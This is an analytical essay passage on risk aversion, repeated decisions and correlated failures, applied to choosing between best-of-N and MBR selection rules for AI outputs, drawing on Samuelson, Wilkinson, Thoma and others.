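The theorem depends on its condition, and Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying it more widely. Someone who would refuse the toss today but accept it when richer may reasonably accept a long series. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that accepting such a series is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". Exponential utility, the form behind the entropic score for cautious selection, is an exception because past wins and losses never change the attitude to the next gamble. With utility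 −e^(−x/10), best-of-4 at v = 5 is worth the same as a certain 0.94 per prompt however many prompts there are, so MBR is always the better choice.

For other utility functions, the number of repetitions can be very large. *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (Wilkinson, 2022) compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. The gamble cures 0.01 more people on average. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured switches to the gamble only after more than 2,540 repetitions, and an agent with logarithmic utility needs at least 5,060.

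Wilkinson reports that 11 repetitions are enough for a risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² to switch to the gambles, but this figure appears to be a mistake. By the formula above, eleven gambles are worth only about 1.1, compared with 11 for eleven certain cures, and the agent would switch at roughly 320,000 repetitions. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's conclusion that risk aversion still makes a difference when stakes are high or similar decisions are few.

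Repetition takes effect much sooner in the running example because the gamble is less extreme. At v = 5, the same risk-weighted agent prefers MBR on a single prompt but switches to best-of-4 if it plans for about 280 or more independent prompts together. Over 10,000 prompts, the chance that best-of-4 gives a lower total than MBR is about 1 in 2,000.

The right rule can therefore depend on who is deciding. A user with one medical question faces a single gamble, while the developer faces thousands. Thoma discusses this for self-driving cars. Suppose staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one person and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two. A driver might reasonably stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 independent cases, however, always staying in lane kills about 300 people and always changing lanes kills about 200, and a regulator could hardly justify the extra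 100 deaths.

A system that reflects users' caution will almost certainly produce a worse total result, while one that follows the average will make choices for people that they would not make for themselves. Thoma mentions letting users adjust risk settings or, where a developer can't know a user's attitude to risk, adopting the most cautious reasonable one. Adjustable settings would be fairly easy to offer for selection rules, since a developer can change N or a threshold for each request. They suit cases where the user bears the harm, but make much less sense where somebody else does.

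### Rare harm over many prompts

If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million, a million independent answers include at least one with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

To keep the chance of any harmful answer in a million below 1%, the developer would need a failure probability of about one in a hundred million per answer. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million independent answers with no failures. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, and the scorer ranks the harmful output first, a million best-of-100 answers would contain about a hundred harmful ones.

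These numbers alone are not a reason to make the system more cautious, because a million answers multiply the good as well as the harm and leave the ratio between them unchanged. Samuelson makes a related point about insurance. An insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss, and the risk to each of the insurer's owners falls only if more owners share the business. Serving more users is like adding ships. It makes the average result more predictable but doesn't help the person who receives D.

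### When one flaw causes many failures

Thoma's calculations and the figures for 280 and 10,000 prompts all assume that the cases are independent. A flaw in a scorer can easily break this assumption, because the same scorer is used for every prompt.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the scorer has a flaw that makes best-of-4 return D on 39.4% of all prompts, and a 90% chance that D never appears. The overall chance of D per answer is still 3.94%, and the mean at v = 5 is still 1.046. But over 10,000 prompts, best-of-4 would total about 12,900 with probability 90% and about −11,900 with probability 10%, while MBR would total 10,000. Adding more prompts doesn't average out this risk, because the results all depend on whether the scorer has the flaw. The agent with r(p) = p² values best-of-4 at 0.82 per prompt, compared with 1 for MBR, so it keeps choosing MBR.

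Even a weak correlation between outcomes limits how much they average out. With a correlation of 0.01, the outcomes of a million prompts average out only about as much as those of a hundred independent prompts, according to the formula that Bay and Yearick apply to repeated attempts at one problem.

However, shared flaws can be easier to find. If D appeared on 39.4% of prompts, a test of ten labelled prompts would have a 99% chance of revealing it. A developer who releases a system gradually and watches the results could stop after a few failures. This works only if the test prompts trigger the flaw and someone recognises the harm. A flaw that affects only legal questions in one language, or one that takes months to do visible damage, could go undetected and cause thousands of failures.

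### When later gains can't make up for a loss

Averages are also misleading when one loss ends the series. In *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a bet that triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. Someone who stakes everything ten times in a row ends with about 58 times the original money on average, but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending with any money.

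The same can happen to a deployed system. Suppose D does 5 units of harm and also ends the service, because it destroys the customer's only database or because a regulator steps in. A system using best-of-4 then lasts about 25 answers on average. Its expected total is higher than MBR's for up to three prompts and lower from the fourth onwards, and it can never exceed 26.5, while MBR's keeps growing. Even an operator with no risk aversion would then have reason to choose MBR, because the value of −5 understated the loss from D by leaving out all the answers the system could no longer give.

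Averaging is also harder to justify when the benefits and harms fall on different people. If best-of-4 gives 33 users an excellent answer and seriously injures four others, the total may be positive, but the injured users get nothing from the excellent answers. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people should follow the average over a long series of decisions. But he restricts the argument to choices that violate no moral constraints, including constraints against actively imposing a risk of harm on people. His argument could support best-of-N for choosing among summaries of varying quality, but it doesn't cover a rule that makes dangerous medical advice four times as likely in exchange for better answers to everyone else.
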